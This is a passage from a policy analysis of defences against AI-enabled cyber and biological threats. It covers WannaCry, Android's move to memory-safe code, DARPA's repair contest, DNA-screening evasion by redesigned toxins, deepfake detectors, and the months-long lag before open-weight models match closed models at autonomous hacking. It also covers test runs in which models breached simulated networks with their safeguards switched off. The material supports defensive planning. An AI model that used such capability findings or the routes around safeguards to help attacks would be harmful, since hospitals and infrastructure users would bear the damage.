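RADIUS, a 1991 standard, controls logins to many Wi-Fi and company networks. In 2024, twenty years after the first MD5 collisions, researchers showed how to attack it through MD5 (CWI's *Vulnerability demonstrated in RADIUS/UDP network protocol*). Git is the program most software developers use to store and share code. Its maintainers plan to switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, in their next major version, but the hosting site GitHub does not yet support it, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*. Git reduces the danger by checking for signs of the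 known collision attacks. NIST (2022) set a deadline of the end of 2030 for finishing the move away from SHA-1, 25 years after the theoretical attack.

Defenders did not have to build anything in either case. For SHA-1, the replacement was already a standard when the attack appeared, so the build time B in the earlier inequality was zero, but 12 years of warning were still not enough for many users. Much of the delay came before anyone enforced a deadline. CWI dates the main effort to replace SHA-1 in website certificates to 2015. By early 2017, browsers were starting to mark the remaining SHA-1 certificates as insecure, which gave website owners a strong reason to replace them, but nobody could put the same pressure on makers of network equipment.

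Flame also shows how much harm one unconverted system can do. Microsoft had converted most of its systems, but computers running Windows trusted the one it had missed. A planner who measures rollout by the share of systems converted may therefore be too optimistic when a single old system can compromise all the others.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA had already built a hacking tool that exploited the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch was released, attackers launched WannaCry, a program that used the tool to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days.

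Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted almost 600 general practices in England and at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The health service recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the real number was over 19,000. In five areas, ambulances had to take emergency patients to more distant hospitals.

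The health service's technology agency told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, and the government had told them in 2014 to stop using Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. But most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free. The health department could not tell which trusts had followed the advice. Some scanners ran old versions of Windows that only the manufacturer could update. The technology agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

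More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and others relied on infected neighbours for records or test results. The department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it with local organisations, so staff did not know who was in charge and communicated by mobile phone and WhatsApp. A better recovery plan would have reduced the harm even without the patch.

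The attack stopped spreading the same day, largely by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which turned out to act as an off switch. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted 6 per cent fewer patients a day that week, but did not find a rise in deaths.

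The evidence that the patch prevented harm is much stronger than the evidence for the year 2000 repairs. Patched and unpatched computers faced the same program in the same week, and engineers know exactly why it could not use the flaw on a patched one. Comparing whole hospitals is less reliable, because a hospital that patches promptly may be better run in other ways, and some hospitals may never have been exposed to the program. Still, there is little doubt that installing the patch everywhere in April would have prevented most of the disruption. Another month of warning would have helped only the hospitals that would have used the time to protect their computers.

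### Memory-safe code in Android

The Windows flaw behind WannaCry was a memory error. Programs written in C or C++ can write data outside the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory they have already released. An attacker can exploit such mistakes to overwrite a program's instructions or data and take control. The danger has been public knowledge since at least 1988, when the Morris worm used an error of this kind to spread across the early internet.

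*Memory-safe* languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent these mistakes, either by rejecting a program that contains them before it runs or by stopping it when one occurs. Around 2019, Google began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in these languages. It left most of the old C and C++ code unchanged.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
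|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Under 20% |

The number of memory errors fell too, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Less searching by researchers probably doesn't explain the fall, because other kinds of flaw should then have become rarer as well, leaving memory errors' share of the total about the same. Google was also improving its testing tools over these years, so the new languages may be only part of the reason.

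Changing only the new code helped so much, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), because most flaws are in recent code. People gradually find and fix those in older code. Google estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the flaws in existing code halve every two and a half years, which fits that range, and nobody adds new ones, about 81 per cent will be gone after six years without any large rewriting project.

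By November 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust. Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that engineers found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, which they caught before release, and estimates that C and C++ code had about 1,000 times as many per line. The flaw was in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections. Google also had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, so the move to Rust saved work whether or not anyone attacked the code.

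Google didn't have to predict who would attack Android or how, and the protection should stay useful as AI models improve. But it does nothing against a stolen password or a mistake in a program's logic. The move also took six years, even though Google controls its own code and can afford to retrain its programmers. It would probably take much longer for industrial equipment, which is updated slowly.

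### The limits of case histories

These cases are well known partly because of how they turned out. WannaCry is famous because it shut hospitals, but few people remember the many times hospitals installed patches late and weren't attacked. A planner who studied only famous failures would overestimate how often a late patch leads to disaster. Warnings that came to nothing are also hard to count, because few people write about them.

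Hindsight makes past decisions look easier than they were. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption from the year 2000 bug at about 5 per cent and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20 per cent. He had bought a house in the country with a well and a wood stove, partly in case of unrest. The 20 per cent figure now looks too low, but a 5 per cent risk of losing the power grid for days would have justified a lot of spending. Quiggin argues that the evidence for a cheaper approach was decisive by the middle of 1999. But by then most companies had passed their own December 1998 deadline for finishing repairs.

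These cases cannot show what would have happened without the defences. If SHA-1 had not been withdrawn early from many uses, criminals might have forged signatures after 2017, or they might have found easier ways to steal. Android's records give the number of flaws, not the number of attacks that would have exploited them. WannaCry comes closest to a fair comparison, but it covers only one attack and one patch.

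In all four cases, people could also repair most of the damage afterwards. A company could correct a wrong bill, and a hospital could restore its files and rebook an appointment. That is why "fix on failure" was a reasonable policy for many systems in 1999. It would be a very poor policy for an engineered pandemic, and none of these cases shows how much more a society should spend on preparing for a failure it cannot fix.

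## Controlled tests of defences built ahead of a threat

Experiments allow a fairer comparison than case histories, because researchers can choose the attack, run it against the defence and count what gets through. They have done this for automatic software repair, DNA screening and detectors of AI-generated media. They have also used AI to prove that certain programs cannot crash, whatever data an attacker sends them.

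### Automatic software repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The organisers chose 24 open-source programs, many of them important to infrastructure or health care, and planted 63 flaws in them.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that experts wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on real ones from the past. If the organisers had reused published flaws, the AI models might have remembered the answers. The organisers hid 33 of the flaws anywhere in a program and put the other 30 in a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours. A system scored points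 for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. These totals count a flaw as found or patched if any team found or patched it.

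Because the programs were real, they also contained flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later reported 25 flaws in ten projects and 12 patches.

DARPA gave the average cost as $152 a task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a warning about a flaw was correct. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending in the final at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that somebody patched. The cost per patched flaw is so much higher partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws. It excludes two years of development and the time maintainers need to check a patch.

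A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair programs and had experts review the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one program and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges. The two highest-placed teams did better, but roughly a sixth of the winner's patches and a fifth of the runner-up's were still wrong. A hospital that installed such a patch might wrongly believe it had fixed the flaw.

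Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. *Fuzzing*, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one breaks it, found 34 of the 63 when Zhang and colleagues ran it alone. AI helped more with flaws that random inputs rarely reach, such as one that requires a correctly formatted PDF file to trigger it. Six of the seven teams found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed.

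On the other hand, some teams scored badly for reasons unrelated to their methods. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that finished second and third. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only fuzzing and a basic repair program would have come in the top three. The results therefore probably understate what the methods could do. AI models have also become much better at this work since the contest.

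Every finalist had to release its system as open-source software, and DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million to help the teams fit their tools into real infrastructure software. But the teams had built their systems for clusters of cloud computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, while many maintainers of open-source software have one machine and very little money. Researchers at Georgia Tech have started a project to adapt the tools. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, has since reported 62 new flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and released patches for 36. These results are encouraging, but the team was reporting on its own tool, and the patches still have to reach the people who run the software.

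### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers' screening software looks for known dangerous sequences, but AI protein-design tools can produce a different sequence that may do the same job. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, tested whether the software would recognise redesigned versions of a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper.

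A White House biosecurity official advised the researchers not to circulate their paper. They worked with the makers of the screening software on a fix before publishing, a practice software engineers call *coordinated disclosure*. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years after the first test.

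Thousands of redesigned sequences got past the original software in the study. After the update, the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous ones, GlobalSpec reported. The 2023 result of nearly zero came from a different test, so the two figures don't show a rise on the same sequences. The improvement was still large, and it came from changing software that suppliers already used.

All the sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows whether the proteins would work. If many would not, the study overstated how exposed the suppliers were, and the missed 3 per cent may include few real dangers. But the update could also catch less than 97 per cent of other kinds of redesign, because its makers built it to catch a known kind. One scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that people might create in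 future. Integrated DNA Technologies, a supplier that took part, concluded that the industry needs to keep testing its tools against new designs.

The study did not test suppliers' checks on their customers, and a better design tool does nothing to make a suspicious customer look legitimate.

### Detecting AI-generated media

Detectors of AI-generated images, sound and video show a much larger gap between their performance in the laboratory and in real use. Researchers usually score them by *AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50.

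*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated in 2024. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier test sets. Halving a nearly perfect AUC leaves a detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and they were less accurate than human forensic analysts. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with a smaller drop, from about 99 per cent on controlled data to about 80 per cent on WildDeepfake, a set of faces collected from the internet.

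These failures follow from how a detector learns. Its developers train it on real and fake examples, and it picks up whatever separates them, including faint traces that a generator leaves in its output. A generator built on different principles leaves different traces. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) therefore favours training detectors on output from older generators and testing them on output from those released later. Earlier work of this kind found that detectors' performance dropped significantly whenever the design of generators changed in a major way.

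The examples can also differ in ways unrelated to whether they are fake. If a collection's real photographs are more compressed than its fakes, a detector can score well by recognising compression. GenImage, a widely used set of millions of images, has this known problem. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. People resize and recompress both real and fake images online, so the shortcut stops working there.

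Better training data helps deepfake detectors, although it cannot show them what the next generator will produce. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) found it very important to train on pairs, each with a real video and a fake made from it, so that the two differ in little except the manipulation. It also found that older but varied collections can be more useful than recent ones alone.

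Even a detector that keeps its accuracy can produce mostly false alarms, because fakes are rare on most platforms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of a million videos are fake and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both real and fake videos. It will flag 9,000 fakes and 99,000 real videos, so only about one flagged video in twelve is fake. AUC does not capture this problem, because it does not depend on how common fakes are. A bank that checks a few suspicious calls could use this detector, but a social network that removed everything the detector flagged would remove mostly real videos.

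### Proving that a program cannot crash

Repairing flaws, updating screening tools and retraining detectors all require someone to find the problem first, whereas a mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic produced the proofs with Theorem, a software verification company.

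They started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library in it comes with small test programs that feed the library data and check for crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A ten-byte file can have 2⁸⁰ different contents, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 38 million years.

Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. OpenNET's report on the project (2026) put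 the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads a common type of data file.

The proofs cover the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine them. But they apply only under the conditions that Anthropic and Theorem described mathematically. They assume a RISC-V processor, while most servers and personal computers use x86, and the same library compiles to different instructions on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof for a complete x86 program and notes that x86 is notably harder to describe mathematically.

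The proofs also assume that a program does one thing at a time and includes all its code, and that the hardware works correctly. An application may use a library in ways that the test programs don't. Where Claude had to repair a library before proving anything, the guarantee covers only the repaired version, and people running the old one are no safer.

The largest omission is harmful behaviour that does not cause a crash. For example, a program that accepts any password can run without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such *logic bugs* break the unwritten rules of how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools look for. "No crash" is easy to state because it is the same property for every program, but to rule out a logic bug, somebody first has to write down what the particular program is supposed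 to do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that describing the right behaviour is now the bottleneck, since AI has made proofs much easier to produce. A proof cannot show that the description is right, but people can still test it. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95 per cent of the time, and the differences were known special cases.

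Proofs can also cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, without changing that code. One is that somebody who steals a user's current keys can't read older messages. A computer checked the proof's roughly 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of definitions it depends on.

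### What happens when attackers adapt

| Defence | Result in the test | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic repair | Patched 43 of 63 planted flaws | Find a flaw that nobody has repaired |
| DNA screening | Caught 97% of the most dangerous redesigned sequences after an update | Use a design tool that the update did not anticipate |
| Media detection | No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on internet material | Use a new generator |
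| Proof | No crash at 239 entry points for any input under 64 megabytes | Exploit something that the proof does not cover |

Mathematical proof should be the longest-lasting defence, because even a stronger AI model cannot find a crash that the proof rules out. The model can still look for a logic bug or steal a password, as it can against the memory-safe code that Google adopted for Android. A proof also covers only one version of a program, so developers need a new one whenever they change the code. This used to make proofs impractical for most software, but it matters less if AI can produce them in weeks.

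A correct patch is also permanent, but it removes only one flaw. How much it helps depends on how many similar flaws remain and how quickly attackers find them, neither of which the contest measured. If a program has five flaws that would each let an intruder in, repairing four may only delay a determined attacker. Repeated repair can eventually make an attack much harder, though, if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them.

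Screening and media detection both compare new material with what people already know, so both need constant updates. Screening is probably in the stronger position, because a redesigned toxin still has to work as a toxin, which limits how far a designer can depart from the original. A fake video only has to convince its viewers, and generators are getting better at that. Generator makers are also trying to remove visible faults for commercial reasons, so detectors would become less effective even if no criminal tried to evade them.

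None of these tests included an attacker who kept adapting to the defence. The DNA researchers came closest, playing the attacker themselves to improve the software, but then they stopped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let teams attack one another's patches. That would measure real protection better than a fixed set of planted flaws, particularly if the attackers could study each patch first.

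Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. In the media tests, detectors judged a file alone, whereas a platform can also look at who posted it and a bank can call the customer back. In the DNA study, a sequence that passed screening counted as a failure, although a real attacker would still have had to get past any customer checks, make the protein and find a way to use it. Planners should therefore ask which barriers a test left out and whether the same attacker could easily get past those too.

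The benefit of all these defences depends on adoption. If half the users of a program install each patch, a repair system that patches 68 per cent of flaws protects the average user from only 34 per cent of them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, recommends funding proofs for small, widely used programs, but only when there are concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. The same condition would have been useful in the AI Cyber Challenge, where DARPA set aside $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams and $1.4 million for putting the tools to use.

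## Measurements of warning time and of society's readiness

Even a well-funded rollout of defences fails if attackers get the capability first. Researchers estimate the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, by measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The buffer ends when an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can then remove its safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. Several groups measured this lag in 2026, but far fewer have tried to measure how ready society will be when the buffer ends.

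### How researchers estimate the lag

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model, finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better, and counting the months from then until the open-weight model's release. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "no better".

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests into one score. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average.

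The rule is generous, since a model can lose 95 of 100 comparisons and still count as level. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. As a rough check, gaining 8 points at that rate would take about seven months.

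The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that the open ones lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Companies also keep some of their best closed models to themselves, so no index can include them.

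For hacking, the most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software, and allowed five attempts at each. It also tested them in simulated computer networks, called *cyber ranges*, where an attack takes many steps.

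On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. In the networks, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. The score also does not show whether a model stalled because it could not solve a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

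### Why the estimates differ

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that past trends suggest a lag of about eight months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months. Two other estimates cover only hacking. The Decoder reported one from Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one from October 2026 for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag in months |
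|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates for general ability, which rely mostly on public tests, are consistent with "a few months", while AISI's range for 2025 and the results on private tests are consistent with eight months. For planning around AI-assisted hacking, the hacking estimates are the relevant ones, and the latest run from four to seven months.

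The lag also varies widely around its average. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks each open-weight model that set a new record on another index, and finds lags from 2.2 to 9.8 months, with the widest gap in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. So defenders can't know whether the next dangerous capability will take two months or ten to spread.

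The same lag means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model six months behind can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leading model can at the slower rate, and about 40 per cent as long at the faster rate. Faster progress therefore gives defenders with the best closed models a bigger advantage while the buffer lasts, but it also means that attackers' tools improve more every six months.

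### A timeline of autonomous hacking

AISI uses simulated networks to track how well AI systems can attack a network without human help. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, is a company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in.

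| Date in 2026 | Event | What the date measures |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones | First demonstration, on a small undefended network |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, the second model to finish it | A second developer reaches a similar level |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | Public access to a model of the same class, with safeguards |
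| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and promises the weights in two weeks | Open-weight models reach the closed level of early 2026 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Public access to a stronger model, with safeguards |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Access to a strong hacking model without enforceable safeguards |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy | Published proof of attacks on a hardened network |

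Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. Anthropic restricted access to it, but OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5, within weeks. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and slightly outscored Mythos Preview on a set of expert tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Restricting access to a model therefore gains little time if a close competitor releases a similar one.

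Even the date of a first demonstration is approximate. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Anthropic had improved the model without launching a new one, so a planner who watched only for launches would have missed the change.

In June Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the public version would pass some requests to a weaker model. The public release formally ended the restricted period after about two months, but for attackers it ended only if they could get round the safeguards. The date when open-weight models arrive is therefore more important.

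GLM-5.3 probably had not reached the level of Mythos Preview. Counting back Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai still considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, removed material on cyberattacks from its training, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights came out about seven months after Mythos Preview, in line with the measured lag. However, one test score does not show that Kimi can finish The Last Ones, and if it can't, the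 buffer for that capability has not ended.

Open-weight models may take longer than usual to catch up this time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight models kept to their own trend, they would need those seven months on top of the usual lag. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump. Kimi's rise from 33 to 81 per cent, however, suggests that open-weight models can jump too.

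The December result is the most worrying, although the test favoured the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI's blog post on the test adds that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

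AISI published this result three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. OpenAI had already classed the model as Critical, so there was an earlier warning. But an organisation that waited for an independent test of a whole attack would have lost about half of a six-month buffer.

### From a test score to a real attack

A lag between test scores measures when a tool becomes available, but real attacks may come later because real networks are defended. In AISI's July study, the simulated networks had no security staff, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in tests of avoiding detection, the skill an attacker needs most against an alert defender, Astra scored 52 per cent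 and Sol 51. Criminals also have to choose victims, collect ransoms and avoid arrest, which none of the tests covers.

Attacks may also come sooner than the lag suggests, since an attacker doesn't need the best model. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. In September 2025, seven months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its models.

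How early an attacker gains a capability also depends on how much they can spend. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours when testers let it process two million tokens (small pieces of text), and 10.5 hours when they allowed ten million. A rich attacker may therefore have a capability months before a test with a low token limit detects it. Open-weight models also make repeated attempts cheap. A full run in one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek doesn't get as far.

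Some attackers don't need to wait for an open-weight model. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a state such as China could develop its own model or copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. For a power company that worries mainly about hostile states, the buffer may be much shorter than four months.

### Indicators of readiness

In the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and their co-authors try to measure, before any harm occurs, how well a country could cope with AI risks. They divide readiness into three parts, each of which needs measurable indicators. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. *Coping capacity* means the resources for responding and recovering immediately after a shock. *Adaptive capacity* means policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

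| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; share of users who install patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; stocks of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure | Long-term emergency planning; screening of DNA orders |

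The data can come from official statistics, from experts or from questionnaires that local officials fill in. Gandhi and his co-authors tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, in checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and in the government's own cybersecurity. They did not calculate an overall score. They could not tell whether Australia was ready enough because they had no agreed standard or results from other countries to compare it with.

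For biology, an existing index of health security provides detailed results. The data are worst for cybersecurity, the fastest-moving risk. No cybersecurity index with usable detail was found, and much of the other information was out of date.

Some indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The framework suggests using the number of people in a country with accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as a stand-in for the number of security professionals. But a country with many programmers could still have hospitals with nobody to install a patch. National averages don't show such hospitals, which Ee and Kraprayoon call "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations used to escape many attacks because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI agents could remove that protection.

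None of the suggested indicators directly measures rollout time, although the share of users who install patches comes close. The number of days before nine in ten hospitals have installed an urgent patch would be more useful, because a planner could compare it with the buffer.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to companies that supply AI agents in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They examine how a company's choices affect everyone else's readiness. A company increases vulnerability when its agents are widely used, especially in critical infrastructure, because more people suffer if the agents fail. It increases coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help after an incident. It increases adaptive capacity by searching for failures in advance, sharing what it finds and restricting dangerous uses.

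Simons and colleagues tested this approach on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a monitoring tool exists, but not how many customers have switched it on. They are also wary of the word "resilience", because companies have used it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation, and because it can shift responsibility from the firms that create a risk to the people who live with it. Assessing the companies themselves is a sensible response to that problem.

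The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing work on resilience as uneven and largely untested. Most of the indicators would not reveal the lack of testing, because they count plans, staff and supplies without checking whether these work. Before WannaCry, England's health service would have scored a point for having a plan for cyberattacks, even though it had not rehearsed the plan.

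### Who can act within the buffer

Four to seven months is enough for some defenders. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write that companies such as Mozilla, which control their own software, may have needed only a few weeks with Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Cloud providers and security companies can also improve protection for many customers at once.

Hospitals and utilities need longer because they have to test a new tool, train people to supervise it and fit it in without interrupting their services. Ee and Kraprayoon expect that training enough skilled staff could take years, and note that flawed hardware can stay in use for decades. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and many hospitals had not yet installed even that patch.

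Governments use up part of the buffer while deciding what to do. The American government started a voluntary testing scheme in early June 2026, nearly two months after Mythos Preview appeared. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, having spent almost three months on the question without settling on a policy.

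Biological defences are the hardest to get ready within the buffer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring all take a long time to prepare. The lag for biological capabilities may also differ from the lag for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields.

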